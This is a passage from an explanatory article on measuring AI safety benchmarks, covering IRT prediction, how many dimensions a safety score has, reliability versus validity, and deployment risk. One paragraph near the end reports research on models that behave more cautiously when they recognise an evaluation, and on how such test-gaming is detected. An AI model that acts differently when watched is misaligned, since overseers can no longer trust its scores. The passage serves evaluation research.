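A stable estimate should also help predict data left out of the fit. Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiding some of the data, fitting the model to the rest and predicting which hidden answers were safe. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unsafe one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

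| Hidden data | Full IRT model | IRT model without τ | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of answers | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| One language at a time | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.701 |
| One model family at a time | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

For a hidden language, IRT has a large advantage over the best baseline because it uses each configuration's ability and each prompt's difficulty, both estimated from the other nine languages, while the baseline uses only each configuration's average safety. The term τ doesn't help here because the fit includes no data from the hidden language with which to estimate its gaps.

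A simple lookup predicts a hidden model family's answers better than IRT does. The lookup uses how often the other four families answered the same prompt safely in the same language. IRT loses its main advantage here because it can't place the hidden family's models on the ability scale without any of their answers. The very stable θ values of existing models are therefore of little help in predicting how a newly released model from another developer will answer, until someone runs at least a few prompts on it.

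The same test provides some of the best evidence about whether the gaps carry over to other models. Adding τ improved the predictions for every hidden family, by 0.027 on average, so at least some of the gaps also appear in models from a developer whose models were not used to estimate them.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), an IRT model from the research institute Ai2 that estimates more than one ability for each language model, had similarly mixed results on a much broader set of tests. It correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumed a model would do as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. But the benchmark's plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their performance on held-out questions.

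### A stable score can mix several traits

A score can be reliable even if it combines unrelated abilities. For example, a benchmark could consist equally of harmful requests and factual questions, with no relationship between how well models refuse the requests and how truthfully they answer the questions. If each part has the same variance and a reliability of 0.95, the combined score also has a reliability of 0.95. A model that refuses well but often makes false statements could get the same total on every run as a model with the opposite profile.

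Researchers look for separate traits by testing how many dimensions they need to describe the differences between models. Zhang and colleagues required the largest eigenvalue, the amount of variance a dimension captures, to be at least 3 times the next largest. On MultiJail the ratio was 7.37, and they found one dominant dimension. On XSafety it was only 3.31, so they call the evidence for a single dimension there borderline.

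Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got a different answer from eight benchmarks and 134 models. One factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, while three explained 77%:

- **Refusal strictness** covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, a set of harmful requests in unusual literary styles, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end.
- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
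- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a health benchmark.

Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.01 with truthfulness and 0.65 with contextual harm. Two factors did better than three on some criteria, so the researchers regard only the need for at least two as firmly established.

These results are compatible with the single dimension found in MultiJail. Nearly all of its prompts test whether a model refuses a harmful request, so the benchmark barely measures truthfulness or excessive refusal. The finding supports using one score for refusing the kinds of requests in MultiJail, but not for safety as a whole.

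Even a benchmark of harmful requests can contain several dimensions. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. They fitted IRT models to 80% of the answers and measured the probability each fit gave to the actual outcomes of the rest. The typical probability, converted from their log-loss figures, was 62% for an ordinary one-dimensional 2PL and 72% for the best one-dimensional model, which also allows for guessing. It rose to 77% with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests with added context and requests for copyrighted text.

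An overall score that mixes several kinds of refusal can also create misleading differences between developers, making one developer's models look unusually weak on certain prompts. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the two groups still passed some items at different rates. Most of these differences disappeared when the models were matched on ability within the same type of request.

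BenchMIRT covers 100 open-weight models and 16 benchmarks, ten of them from a safety suite. Ai2 ran the fitting procedure without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. General reasoning and safety emerged as the two main dimensions, and they reappeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis. HarmBench had an absolute correlation of 0.90 with the safety dimension (the direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary), and several jailbreak benchmarks had similar correlations.

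BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. Its questions require a model to track who did what and to rely on evidence instead of a stereotype, so a model that reasons poorly can fail them without being especially biased. WMDP, which counts ignorance of dangerous topics as safe, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. Both could get excellent coefficients in a split-half check, because reasoning ability is as stable as a model's other traits.

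The dimension labels also call for some caution. "Safety" here mainly means refusing harmful requests, because most of the safety benchmarks in the set test that. BBQ's near-zero correlation shows that avoiding stereotypes is different from refusing jailbreaks, not that avoiding stereotypes is irrelevant to safety. Ai2 also notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce other dimensions, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

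Averaging benchmarks that score refusal in opposite directions can make the average harder to reproduce from a small set of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to reproduce models' average scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from 25 items. The rankings correlated at 0.79 when they used the benchmarks as published, and at 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that a high score on all three meant stricter refusal. The average then measured strictness better, but strictness is not the same as safety, since the reversed score rewards models for refusing harmless requests.

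### Why reliability is still necessary

Reliability checks are still useful, because if a score is mostly noise, its dimensions, correlations and predictions will be too. A score's correlation with an independently measured outcome can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a score with a reliability of zero can't support any interpretation.

This is a good argument for checking reliability first, as Choi and colleagues do when they evaluate language models as judges. They test whether a judge's measurements stay consistent after small changes to its instructions, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They compare the judge's ratings with those of people only if it passes, because otherwise a poor match could simply result from inconsistent judging.

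But a more reliable measure is not always a better one. One benchmark might have a reliability of 0.95 and a true score that correlates at 0.4 with harmful behavior in real use. Another might have a reliability of only 0.60 but a true score that correlates at 0.9. Their observed correlations with harmful behavior would be 0.39 and 0.70, so the noisier benchmark would be far more useful. Making the noisier benchmark four times as long would raise its correlation to 0.83, while no amount of extra data could raise the other's above 0.4. In the 1994 edition of the textbook, Nunnally and his coauthor Ira Bernstein warned against switching to a less valid measure simply because it is more reliable.

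### Evidence about behavior in deployment

A benchmark score only indirectly measures the harm it is meant to help prevent. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and described a chain of proxies in which a set of prompts stands in for a kind of harm and a numerical score for the model's outputs stands in for its behavior. Of these benchmarks, 68% used isolated, single-turn exchanges, and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. A model could get the same score on every rerun and still behave differently in a long conversation or with access to tools.

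A model could also behave differently because it recognizes the test. If it is always more cautious during evaluation, its scores would be very stable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested ways to detect this in models instructed to be extra cautious. One method looks for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones. It detected at least 90% of the runs in which a model was cautious only on certain prompts, but only 35% of those in which it was cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier ability estimate raised detection to 94–97%. A model that has learned to hide its behavior through training might be harder to detect.

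To estimate harm in deployment, researchers also need to know how often people make each kind of request. Consider two assistants tested on 100 requests about drugs and 100 about weapons. Assistant A fails ten drug requests and one weapons request, and assistant B does the reverse, so both fail 5.5% of the benchmark. If a million real conversations include 1,000 drug requests and ten weapons requests, A would fail about 100 times and B about 11 times. But B would have ten times as many weapons failures, and if each did more than 100 times as much harm as a drug failure, B would be more dangerous. Yu and colleagues calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied deployment risk.

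They recommend drawing test prompts from real conversations, checking scores against outcomes in the field and adding a safety margin for situations the benchmark doesn't cover. For an IRT score, the most direct check would be to record θ for a range of models before release and then have people review samples of real conversations with the deployed systems, with their system prompts and filters in place. If models with higher θ gave fewer harmful answers to comparable requests, the score would have some predictive validity. Because harmful answers are rare, the reviewers would need either very large samples or samples with extra conversations on risky topics, reweighted to match normal use. The attenuation formula applies here too, since a small number of recorded failures is a noisy measure of a system's true failure rate.
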